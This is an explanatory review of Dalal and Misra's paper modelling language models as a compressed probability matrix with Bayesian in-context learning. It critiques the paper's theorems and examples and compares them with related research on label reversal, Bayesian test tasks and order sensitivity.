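# "The Matrix: A Bayesian Learning Model for LLMs" by Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra

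## What does the paper say a language model is?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In *The Matrix* (2024), Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra of Columbia University try to describe such programs mathematically without going into how they work internally. They picture a language model as a compressed copy of an enormous table, in which each row corresponds to one possible prompt and lists the probability of each possible next word. They also claim that when a prompt contains examples of a new task, the model revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

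Dalal and Misra posted the paper on 5 February 2024 and replaced it on 24 September with a longer version, retitled *Beyond the Black Box* (2024). The February version is almost entirely theory. The September version keeps the table and the theorems and adds demonstrations on Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta has made public.

Dalal is a statistician who worked at Bell Labs, Xerox, RAND and the insurer AIG before joining Columbia in 2017. The Columbia Data Science Institute lists Bayesian statistics and risk analysis among his fields. Misra is a computer scientist best known for modeling internet congestion, according to his Columbia Engineering faculty profile.

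Misra came to language models through cricket. In the 1990s he co-founded the website that is now ESPNcricinfo, whose statistics database had a search form so daunting that few fans used it. After OpenAI released its model GPT-3 in 2020, he tried to make it translate English questions into a database query language he had invented. As he explained on The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), he wrote about 1,500 questions with their translations. For each new question, his software picked out the few most similar examples, placed them before the question and had GPT-3 continue the text. GPT-3 did so in the invented language, which its training data could not have contained.

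Misra said in Columbia Engineering's *Vishal Misra Develops Revolutionary Search Tool for Data-Hungry ESPN Cricket Fans* that GPT-3 alone solved 5% of the problem, and his team used other parsing techniques for much of the rest. The site's editor, Sambit Bal, announced the finished tool in *Introducing AskCricinfo* (2021). But Misra did not understand why the translation worked. He told The a16z Show that he read the papers on GPT-3's architecture, found no explanation, and started building his own mathematical model.

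### The vocabulary

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Together AI's *How LLMs work*. Given a prompt, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. After "The cat sat on the", an example from Dalal and Misra, "mat" and "couch" get high probabilities and "courage" gets a probability near zero. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce long answers.

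A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. Dalal and Misra extend the term to whole prompts, giving each prompt a single embedding, and they leave aside how a particular architecture computes it.

The cricket tool depended on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability someone gives to something before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the probability after taking that evidence into account. For example, a person might give rain a prior of 0.3 on waking and a posterior of 0.7 after looking at the sky.

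### One row for every prompt

Dalal and Misra begin with all the written text in the world. Every word has some frequency in it, so one can draw a first word at random according to those frequencies. Suppose the draw gives "Protein". Few words are likely to follow, and two of the likelier ones are "synthesis" and "shake". If the next draw is "synthesis", words from biology dominate what comes after; if it is "shake", words about exercise and the gym do. Each choice opens a new distribution, and the process branches like a tree. The matrix is this tree laid out flat, with a row for every sequence of tokens and a column for every token that could follow. A corner of it might look like this, with invented figures:

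| Prompt | "synthesis" | "shake" | "inhibitor" | "recipe" | all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Protein synthesis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Protein shake | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Dalal and Misra call the second and third rows posterior distributions in the February version and conditional distributions in the September version. The later term is better because going from "Protein" to "Protein shake" only means reading a different row of an existing table.

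With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, roughly the figures for an early ChatGPT, the full table would have 50,000^8000 rows, one for each possible prompt. That is about 10^37,592 rows, each with 50,000 entries. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms.

Most of the table is empty. Nearly all sequences of 8,000 tokens are gibberish that nobody will ever write, so their rows do not matter. In the rows that do matter, nearly all the entries are close to zero. For example, "convolutional networks" will hardly ever follow "Protein synthesis". Dalal and Misra simplify by calling these probabilities zero, but real models give every token at least a tiny probability. Even if only one prompt in 10^1,000 made sense, 10^36,592 rows would remain, which is far too many to store.

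Dalal and Misra explain that training pushes a model towards this table because it reduces cross-entropy. If p is the true distribution of the next token, given by the prompt's row in the table, and q is the model's distribution, the cross-entropy is H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when q equals p. Suppose that "mat" follows a prompt 70% of the time and "couch" 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.88 bits. An overconfident model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1.10 bits, and one that gives them 0.5 each scores 1.00.

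This argument is sound for prompts that appear many times in the training text. A prompt thousands of tokens long rarely appears twice, so its row in the training data usually has a single 1, under the token that came next. A model that matched this row perfectly would have memorised a document without learning what else could have followed. Cross-entropy sets the target, but it does not explain how a model produces sensible rows for prompts that appeared once or never in training.

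Dalal and Misra give three reasons why a real model can only approximate the ideal table. The training text is a subset of all text, so many rows are missing. The model must also store what it has learned in far fewer numbers than the table has entries. Finally, it works with embeddings of prompts instead of the prompts themselves, so prompts with similar embeddings tend to get similar rows. This introduces error, but Dalal and Misra also use it to explain how the model can handle unseen prompts.

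### Theorem 1

Let T be the map that takes the embedding of a prompt to its next-token distribution. Dalal and Misra assume that T preserves weighted averages. For any two embeddings e₁ and e₂, and any α between 0 and 1,

T(αe₁ + (1 − α)e₂) = αT(e₁) + (1 − α)T(e₂).

An embedding halfway between two others must therefore produce the average of their two distributions. Theorem 1 is that such a map is continuous if it is bounded, which means that a small enough change in the embedding makes only a small change in the probabilities. The map is bounded because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

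The purpose is to fill in missing rows of the matrix. If a new prompt's embedding lies among embeddings that the model already handles, a weighted average of their rows can stand in for the missing one. Dalal and Misra add that a good model has to keep the embeddings of "love" and "glove" well apart, because the words look alike but call for different continuations.

Dalal and Misra give R^r, the set of all lists of r real numbers, as an example of an embedding space, but the only maps on all of R^r that meet their conditions are constant. Suppose that "mat" has probability 0.2 at one embedding and 0.3 at another. Because T preserves averages, the probability must change at a steady rate along the straight line through both points, so each further step of the same length adds 0.1. Nine steps from the first point, the probability would be 1.1, which is impossible. The same argument applies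 whenever a token's probability differs between two points, so a model that satisfied the theorem on all of R^r would give every prompt the same next-token distribution.

Restricting the embeddings to a bounded region removes the contradiction, and it is a reasonable restriction. But within such a region of R^r, a map that preserves averages is simply a linear function plus a constant, and functions of that kind are always continuous. The assumption does all the work. (The proof has a gap as well. It establishes continuity along each straight line and then asserts it for every sequence of points, a step that is harmless in R^r but can fail in the more general metric spaces that the theorem is meant to cover.)

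Whether real models satisfy the assumption is a separate matter, and they do not. Nearly all of them finish with an operation called softmax, which Yang, Dai and colleagues set out in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). The model turns the prompt c into a list of numbers h_c, multiplies it with the embedding w_x of each token x to get a score called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

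P(x | c) = exp(h_c · w_x) / Σ exp(h_c · w_x′), with the sum running over all tokens x′.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, the first token has probability 0.50 if the two logits are equal and 0.98 if its logit is 4 higher. The average of these probabilities is 0.74, but softmax gives 0.88 at the midpoint, where the gap is 2. Softmax is only the last step of the computation. The many layers between a prompt's embedding and its logits also apply operations that do not preserve averages.

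Dalal and Misra defend the assumption by analogy with a random choice. If one embedding is picked with probability α and the other with probability 1 − α, the expected distribution is the weighted average of their two distributions. This is true of choosing at random between two prompts, but the assumption is about a single prompt whose embedding lies between theirs. With softmax, that prompt can produce a distribution different from the weighted average.

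Real models still have the continuity that Theorem 1 was supposed to establish, because softmax and the usual layers beneath it are continuous. But they don't follow the averaging rule, which Dalal and Misra need to fill in one row of the matrix from others.

### An older table and a newer measurement

Before 2024, Yang and colleagues had already written language modelling as a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token, although their entries were the logarithms of the probabilities. They described its compression in terms of rank, the smallest number of rows from which one can build every row by adding and scaling. If h_c and w_x each contain d numbers, the matrix of the model's logits has rank at most d. Models of the time had a d of a few hundred, but they argued that the true matrix's rank might be as high as the vocabulary size, around 100,000, in which case no amount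 of training could make every row right.

They called this the softmax bottleneck and tested it by building a model that mixes several softmax distributions, which avoids the limit on rank. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the model reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters than the previous best model of its type. The result supports their hypothesis that natural language has high rank, but they acknowledged that it is not proof, because nobody has access to the true matrix.

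Dalal and Misra do not cite this work in the September version. Their contribution beyond it is the Bayesian model, which places a prior over the probabilities in each row and treats the prompt as evidence. They offer less on compression than Yang and colleagues did seven years earlier, because they treat the architecture as a black box.

Later measurements give some support to the idea that such a large table can be compressed. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a bigger matrix, in which each prompt's row contains the logits that follow the prompt alone and those that follow the prompt plus each of many possible continuations. The bottleneck does not force this matrix to have low rank. They sampled pieces of it from a range of open models, using up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, and found that low-rank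 matrices approximate them well.

The evidence is how quickly the patterns shrink in importance. Golowich and colleagues found that the weight of the i-th strongest pattern falls roughly as i^(−a), with a about 0.54 for the model OLMo-7b. When a is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns achieves a given accuracy however large the matrix grows; below 0.5, the number has to grow with the matrix. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of only 0.37 before training, so the structure comes from learning and not from the architecture alone. But 0.54 is only slightly above 0.5. If the weights followed that power law exactly and indefinitely, the first 500 patterns would leave about 60% of the total squared weight unexplained, so "low rank" here could still mean a very large number of patterns.

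An experiment by Golowich and colleagues bears directly on Theorem 1. They wrote a target prompt's row as a weighted combination of the rows for nonsense prompts, which they made by shuffling tokens. They then generated a continuation of the target by running the model on only the nonsense prompts and combining the logits. Over 15 tokens, the resulting distributions stayed closer to the model's real ones than those of an earlier training checkpoint did. So it is possible to fill in one row of the table from others, much as Dalal and Misra had hoped, but the rows have to be combined before softmax. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), states more generally that the logits of modern models have significantly more structure than the probabilities, which are what Theorem 1 averages.

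## How does the paper turn learning from a prompt into Bayesian updating?

Dalal and Misra describe a language model as processing a prompt in two steps. It first finds the stored embeddings closest to the prompt's embedding and takes a prior for the next token from the matching rows of the matrix. It then treats the prompt's own embedding as evidence and updates the prior by Bayes' rule, which gives the next-token distribution. If the prompt appeared in the training data, the posterior equals the prior, so the second step changes the prediction only when the prompt contains something new.

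The matrix already has a row for every prompt, so the Bayesian claim is about how the row for a prompt with three examples relates to the rows for the same prompt with two, one or no examples.

Dalal and Misra's general account of Bayesian updating is incomplete because they never say what the likelihood of an embedding is. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. They also use the prompt twice, first to choose the prior and then to revise it, which would normally make the posterior overconfident. They specify the update only in a worked example where the evidence is a count of labels.

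### Hidden concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues made a similar proposal more than two years earlier in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way. Dalal and Misra did not cite them until the September version, after omitting them from the February one, and there they call their own framework broader because it covers all text generation.

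Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs what tends to follow what. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 ranks "Polish" first. In symbols,

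p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The last factor is the posterior over concepts. Each example multiplies the odds of one concept against another by the ratio of the probabilities they give that example, so the wrong concepts can lose weight exponentially fast.

A prompt like this is odd text, since biographies do not jump from one person to the next. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, as long as each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The proof assumes that text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token from each). It also assumes that the model has learned this distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in training.

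They tested the idea on small models trained on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. The second failure makes Misra's invented cricket language hard for the theory to explain, unless a model can assemble a new concept from familiar parts, a possibility they leave for future work.

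### Theorem 2

To apply Bayes' rule to a row of the matrix, Dalal and Misra need a prior over the row's probabilities. The convenient choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter αᵢ for each token. The expected probability of token i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters. Seeing token i once adds 1 to αᵢ. With two tokens, the Dirichlet is a Beta distribution, whose parameters are written α and β.

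Theorem 2 shows that a finite mixture (a weighted average) of Dirichlet distributions can approximate any prior with a continuous, bounded density. Each observation updates every component's counts and raises or lowers its weight according to how well that component predicted the observation. The theorem extends a 1983 result by Dalal and W. J. Hall for two outcomes.

The proof uses an imaginary experiment. Let u be the prior's density and P a list of token probabilities. Draw n tokens according to P and let xᵢ be the number of times token i comes up. As n grows, the frequencies x/n approach P, so the average of u(x/n) over all possible draws approaches u(P). That average is a sum with one term for each possible list of counts:

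Σ u(x/n) × (constant) × p₁^x₁ p₂^x₂ ⋯ p_m^x_m.

Apart from a constant factor, the product of powers is a Dirichlet density with parameters x₁ + 1, …, x_m + 1. The sum is therefore a mixture of Dirichlets once its weights add up to 1.

The construction needs a very large number of components. With m tokens, there is one for each of the (n + m − 1)! / (n! (m − 1)!) possible lists of counts, which is 1,250,025,000 for 50,000 tokens and n = 2. Even this mixture is very crude. With two draws the frequencies can only be 0, ½ or 1, so it uses the prior's density only at points where one token has all the probability or two tokens share it equally. Raising n to 3 takes about 21 trillion components, and these totals are for a single row. A particular prior may have a much shorter mixture, but the proof does not show how to find it. Dalal and Misra hope the theorem will lead to a small "basis set"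 for designing more efficient models, but the construction does not provide one.

Theorem 2 also requires the prior density to be bounded. This excludes Dirichlet priors that favour rows of mostly near-zero entries, like those of the matrix, because these priors have parameters below 1 and their densities grow without limit as probabilities approach zero. Dalal and Misra nevertheless go on to speak of arbitrary priors. Both priors in their worked example are unbounded, but this causes no problem there because they are Beta distributions and need no approximation.

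### Switching a label

In the example, a model has learned in training to use label A in some context and label B only rarely. The probability of A has a Beta prior with parameters α and β. The prompt then contains n examples that use B instead of A, and the expected probability of A becomes α / (α + β + n). Dalal and Misra calculate this for two priors, both with initial odds of 30 to 1 in favour of A.

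| Examples of B | Probability of A with α = 0.3, β = 0.01 | Probability of A with α = 3, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| 1 | 0.229 | 0.732 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.492 |

After n examples, A's probability is its starting value divided by 1 + n/(α + β), so it has halved when n = α + β. This sum is the prior strength. In the first column, the prior strength is 0.31, so a single example outweighs everything the model learned about the two labels in training. In the second column, it is 3.1, so A's probability has roughly halved after three examples.

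Dalal and Misra say that the result holds for any prior, because mixtures of Betas can approximate any prior. But a mixture need not follow the halving rule. Suppose a prior gives weight 0.97 to Beta(99, 1), which nearly always expects A, and weight 0.03 to Beta(1, 99), which nearly always expects B. Each component has a strength of 100, and a single Beta that strong would barely change after one example. The mixture's probability for A drops from 0.96 to 0.25 after one example of B and to 0.02 after two, because the weight shifts to the second component. This shift is a small case of selecting a hidden concept. Fast learning from a prompt can therefore mean either that the prior is weak, as in the table, or that the model already gave some weight to the other convention.

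The formula also counts labels without regard to what they label. In a test that swaps "positive" and "negative" on film reviews, the prompt usually contains equal numbers of both words, so the count alone would only teach the model that each has a probability of one half. To learn the swap, the model needs separate Beta distributions for favourable and unfavourable reviews, and it has to recognise which kind it is reading. The formula leaves out this recognition, which is a large part of the task.

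The formula suits coin flips better, because only the count matters. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly follow Bayesian updates on biased coins and that their errors come mainly from poor priors. In *BayesBench* (2026), which gives models 100 flips one at a time, predictions usually move in the right direction, more clearly in larger models, but by the wrong amount. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because *BayesBench* compares models against updates from a Beta(1, 1) prior, and a model with a different prior strength would move by a different amount even if it followed Bayes' rule exactly.

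### Why would larger models adapt faster?

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples of each class and reversed a growing share of the labels. They did not reverse the answers used to score the test questions, so a model that learns the reversed rule should score below 50%. When they reversed every label, the OpenAI model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models scored about the same as before. Training also mattered, since Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of it trained to follow instructions never did worse than guessing.

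Dalal and Misra attribute the effect to the strength of the prior. They argue that a larger model acquires more general knowledge and spreads its probabilities over more labels, which leaves a smaller α + β for any two of them. The first column of the table represents a large model and the second a small one. Dalal and Misra chose these values of α and β rather than measuring them in a model.

The values α = 3 and β = 0.1 do not fit the small models that Wei and colleagues tested. With these values, 16 reversed examples would cut the old label's probability to 0.16, but the small models mostly kept the old labels after 16 examples per class. At the same starting odds, that would require a prior strength above 17.

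The Beta arithmetic also doesn't imply that larger models are more flexible. Each observation adds 1 to α or β, so a model that had seen the label words used thousands of times should have a prior strength in the thousands. More training text would make the model less flexible. The three sizes of PaLM learned from the same text, so by this count they would all have the same prior. Spreading probability over more labels weakens the prior for each pair only if the total strength stays fixed, and Dalal and Misra give no reason why it should.

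On a more charitable reading, the prior describes how much label use varies from one document to another. A model could then learn from a great deal of text that conventions vary widely, and α + β would be small however much text it was trained on. Larger models might learn this variation better. This conjecture is reasonable, but the paper does not supply the evidence it needs.

A closer match to the training distribution may not fully explain better in-context learning either. Xie and colleagues trained models with 12 and 16 layers on their artificial text. Both predicted held-out text equally well, but the 16-layer model scored 85% on in-context tasks, while the 12-layer model scored 81%. The researchers left the effect of size as an open question.

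Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a rival account in which larger models pick up more features of the prompt, including irrelevant ones. They analysed a one-layer model that solves linear regression from examples, and measured its size by the rank r of its attention matrix. The best model of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. If those directions already contain everything useful, raising the rank to r′ adds an error of about

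(r′ − r)(‖s‖² + σ²) / M,

where M is the number of examples, ‖s‖² the size of the signal and σ² the noise in the labels. The larger model suffers more from noisy labels because it fits more of the noise. A second analysis, of a non-linear task, reached a similar conclusion, and in tests on Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters reversed labels hurt the larger ones more.

This explains random label errors better than a consistent reversal of the labels. In the regression model the prediction is proportional to the example labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction at any rank. A small model should then follow a complete reversal as readily as a large one, but Wei and colleagues did not see this. The regression model has nothing that corresponds to the meaning of "positive", so it has no prior to overcome.

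Later work on open models confirms that reversed labels are hard to learn. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with correct ones, even with the longest prompts tested. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar gave eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% after correct examples and 47.4% after reversed ones, so it followed neither rule consistently after the reversed examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to reverse its labels than to adopt a persona.

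Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, reproduced the size effect within one model family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They compared prompts of twelve examples with natural labels and with swapped labels to separate the effect of the examples from that of the words' meaning, measuring both in log-odds. The last two columns below come from fitting the Beta formula to their figures, counting the six examples per class as six observations. The odds for the demonstrated label are (α + 6)/β with natural labels and (β + 6)/α with swapped ones.

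| Parameters | Pull of the examples | Pull of word meaning | Fitted α + β | Fitted starting odds for the familiar label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 9.4 | 5 to 1 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 6.0 | 13 to 1 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 4.3 | 92 to 1 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.1 | 219 to 1 |

Wei and colleagues presumed that larger models have stronger priors, while Dalal and Misra need them to have weaker ones. The fit helps to reconcile these views. On these figures, larger models favour the familiar label more strongly at the start but move away from it after fewer examples, so Wei and colleagues are right about the prior's initial bias, and Dalal and Misra are right about how easily examples override it.

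It does not test the Beta model, though, since two parameters can match two numbers at each size. The falling α + β may mean that larger models have weaker priors, or that they get more out of each example. If each example counts as w observations, the old label's probability is α / (α + β + wn), so doubling w has the same effect as halving α and β. Gao and Gao disabled the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, to measure their effects. Between the smallest model and the largest, the combined effect of the heads that favour the correct answer, mostly by reading labels from the examples, grew from 2.1 to 5.9. The effect of those that suppress word meaning grew from 1.7 to 4.0. Weaker priors and greater use of each example probably both contribute, and Dalal and Misra's formula cannot separate them.

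### Composing an answer from examples

Label switching is far simpler than the cricket task, where a model has to write a structured query it has never seen. In the September version, Dalal and Misra add a procedure for writing such queries. They assume that each piece of a question has a matching piece in the answer. For example, "in defeat" matches a field that restricts the results to losses. The procedure picks the example question that is most probable given the new question, takes the answer pieces for the parts the two questions share, and removes those parts from the new question. It repeats this until nothing is left of the new question. For "lowest total by Team0 in defeat", it could take the sort order from one example, the team from another and the restriction to losses from a third.

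Theorem 3 supplies the score. If T is the set of tokens in the new question and T* the set in an example, then

P(T* | T) = ∏(αₜ + 1) ∏αₜ / [(α* + |T|)(α* + |T| + 1) ⋯ (α* + |T| + |T*| − 1)].

The first product runs over tokens in both sets, the second over tokens only in T*, and α* is the sum of all the parameters. Every extra token, even a matching one, multiplies the score by a number below 1, so short examples tend to score higher. Suppose the new question is the paper's "highest losing team total in Tournament0" and there are 100 possible words with a parameter of 0.1 each. The example "biggest Tournament0 total in defeat" is nearly a paraphrase, but even if "biggest" and "defeat" count as matches for "highest" and "losing", the example "lowest team total" scores nearly 30 times higher. A very short example with no words in common can also come first, and then the procedure removes nothing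 and keeps picking the same example forever. Dividing each score by the example's probability without the new question would correct the ranking here.

Dalal and Misra also explicitly assume that every pair of question piece and answer piece the procedure needs appears in at least one example. They allow a near neighbour in the embedding space to replace a missing word, but otherwise they expect in-context learning to fail. This is plausible for an invented query language, because the model can learn the field names only from the prompt, but it is too strict as a general rule. In the nationality prompt that Xie and colleagues used, neither "Marie Curie" nor "Polish" appears in the examples. The examples only show GPT-3 which kind of fact to give, and it supplies the fact from its training.

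## What do the experiments show?

Dalal and Misra did not test any language model in the February version of the paper. For the September version, they adapted an open-source program for running Llama 3 so that it colours each token by its probability, from red for improbable to green for nearly certain. They ran it on a few prompts.

One prompt gave Llama 3 four cricket questions with their translations, followed by a new question, "highest losing team total in Tournament0". The first translation was mostly orange and red, which mark words that the model gave a low probability. By the third translation the probabilities were high, and Llama 3 translated the new question correctly. Probabilities for the English questions stayed low throughout, because a question can continue in many ways.

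Dalal and Misra then replaced the third example, the only one that used the field 'result': ['loss'], with an irrelevant one. Llama 3 instead used another field from the prompt, 'toss': ['lost'], which selects teams that lost the coin toss before the match. They explain that this was the closest match to "losing" in the examples. The output also includes 'sortorder': ['reverse'], an error they do not mention. An earlier example had used this field for "lowest team total", so the query would list the lowest totals first.

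In another demonstration, Dalal and Misra inserted a false name for the chairman of the US Federal Reserve into a news story about falling markets. When the story reached a request for comment, Llama 3 reused the false name with high confidence.

Dalal and Misra did not calculate a posterior for any of these prompts, so they could not compare the colours with one. A program that searched the prompt for similar passages and copied what came next would also assign higher probabilities to its predictions as examples accumulated. It would reuse the chairman's name, and it could pick a wrong field when the right one was missing. Their own account of the prompt's influence is close to copying. Each stretch of the prompt gives probability 1 to the token that followed it, and the model blends this with what it learned in training. The demonstrations fit Bayesian updating, but copying could produce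 much the same results.

### Tasks with a known answer

A stricter test needs a task with a known posterior. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built several such tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. They trained small models from scratch on each task and compared the models' predictions with the exact Bayesian ones.

In the simplest task, every sequence uses a new random code that matches each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs (a bijection). There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, far too many to memorise. The model sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for each new input. After ten pairs, the exact posterior gives each of the ten unused outputs a probability of 0.1.

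Agarwal and colleagues mainly compared the model's predictive entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a prediction is, with the correct value. An even choice among N outputs has an entropy of log₂ N, so the correct value falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 3.32 after ten pairs and to 1 when two outputs remain. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with only 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so they also compared the full distributions. For new inputs, the transformer misplaced about 2.7% of the probability.

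However, this task is not demanding. A model can get the exact posterior for every new input by spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs, without tracking which input went with which output.

A second, harder task uses hidden Markov models, which Xie and colleagues assumed, with five states and five symbols. Each sequence starts with the probabilities that govern it, and the model has to keep revising how likely each state is. On sequences of the training length, 20 steps, a transformer of similar size came within 0.000075 bits of the exact entropy. Its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. These errors are still small, but the result depends heavily on the set-up. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer with about the same number of parameters was off by 0.049 bits.

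That comparison also qualifies the 2024 paper's claim that next-token training is the critical feature and the architecture can be treated as a black box. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence into a fixed-size memory, did well on the codes, but its predictions were off by 0.411 bits on the hidden process. Mamba, a newer design that also carries a running memory, was off by only 0.024 bits. All the models had the same training objective, so the objective alone does not produce accurate Bayesian predictions.

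The meaning of "Bayesian" also changed. In the 2024 paper, the prior is a distribution over the next-token probabilities in a row of the matrix. In the wind tunnels, the posterior is over a hidden fact about the current task, such as which code generated the pairs. This hidden fact is closer to the hidden concepts of Xie and colleagues than to the Beta priors of the label-switching example. Agarwal and colleagues specify that they are describing the function from inputs to predictions, not a posterior over the network's weights.

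### From small models to language models

In a companion study, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for the same internal structure in open language models. In the wind-tunnel transformers, certain vectors inside the last layer lay roughly along a curve ordered by predictive entropy. They found related patterns in six model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, though the strength varied widely. They expressly do not claim that these models compute true Bayesian posteriors for natural language, where nobody knows the correct posterior.

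They also gave five of the models up to eight examples such as "happy is positive" and compared their entropy with that of a Bayesian model of the labels. The average error ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If the entropy is that of the next label, these errors are large. In the Bayesian model, even eight identical labels lower the entropy only from 1 bit to 0.70, so a program that always gave each label a 50% probability would never be off by more than 0.30 bits. Four of the five models had average errors above that. The evidence for Bayesian behaviour here is that uncertainty changed in the way the Bayesian model predicts. In every model except DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the main internal direction followed the Bayesian entropy, with correlations of about 0.65 to 0.80.

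Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether a model depends on this direction. Removing it from five layers of Pythia-410M cut its correlation with entropy from 0.27 to 0.07 but changed the model's accuracy on the labelling task by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the computation but does not carry it out. Finding the same pattern in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts in a Bayesian way.

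*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) compares small models and commercial ones on the same task. A coin toss decides whether a code on 16 numbers is an arbitrary bijection or a two-way code, in which if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. After the model sees 3 map to 9 and 7 map to 2, the exact probability of a two-way code is 0.55. If it then sees 9 map to 3, the probability rises to 0.95, because this outcome is certain under a two-way code but has only a 1 in 14 chance under an arbitrary bijection.

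| Model | Average error in entropy (bits) | Average error in the probability of a two-way code |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on the task | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.07 | 0.42 |

Dalal and colleagues judge GPT-4o the best of the commercial models and report that its error was 55 times that of the small transformer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly lower entropy error but was much worse at telling the two kinds of code apart.

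They caution that the comparison is uneven. The small transformer had trained on exactly this task, while the commercial models had not. The researchers could also read the small transformer's full probability distribution, but for the OpenAI models they had only the five most probable tokens, and for Claude and Gemini they estimated the distribution from 20 samples per question. The commercial models were also old by July 2026. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

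Another problem is that the prompt described the function to the commercial models as a bijection but did not mention two-way codes or that they would make up half the functions. A perfect Bayesian who gave two-way codes a prior of 1% instead of 50% would be off by about 1.3 bits when first asked where 9 maps in the example above. The errors in the table therefore reflect both faulty updating and a reasonable difference in priors.

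### Does the order of the examples matter?

The label-switching formula depends only on how many times each label appears, so three As followed by three Bs should have the same effect as three Bs followed by three As. The September version lists sensitivity to prompt order as a limitation of language models, but doesn't reconcile this with the formula.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test. When the order of the data doesn't matter, Bayesian predictions have the martingale property, which means that if a model generates more data and adds them to its prompt, its prediction should stay the same on average. For example, with a Beta(1, 1) prior, two heads and one tail make the probability of heads 0.6. A generated head would raise it to 0.667, and a generated tail would lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.6 × 0.667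 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The generated flips contain no new information, so a shift in the average would mean that the model had learned from its own output.

The experiments compared how the models and a Bayesian reference model continued three kinds of artificial data. In the coin-flip test, the models saw 50 flips and generated either 25 or 100 more. Most passed on the short continuations, with GPT-4 the main exception, but their predictions drifted more often on the long ones. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 clearly failed, while GPT-3.5 did not. The third test used sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the reference.

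Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They recognise that small lapses can add up over a long continuation. If the chance of a lapse is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore kept most continuations short and removed outliers, so such lapses are unlikely to explain all the failures.

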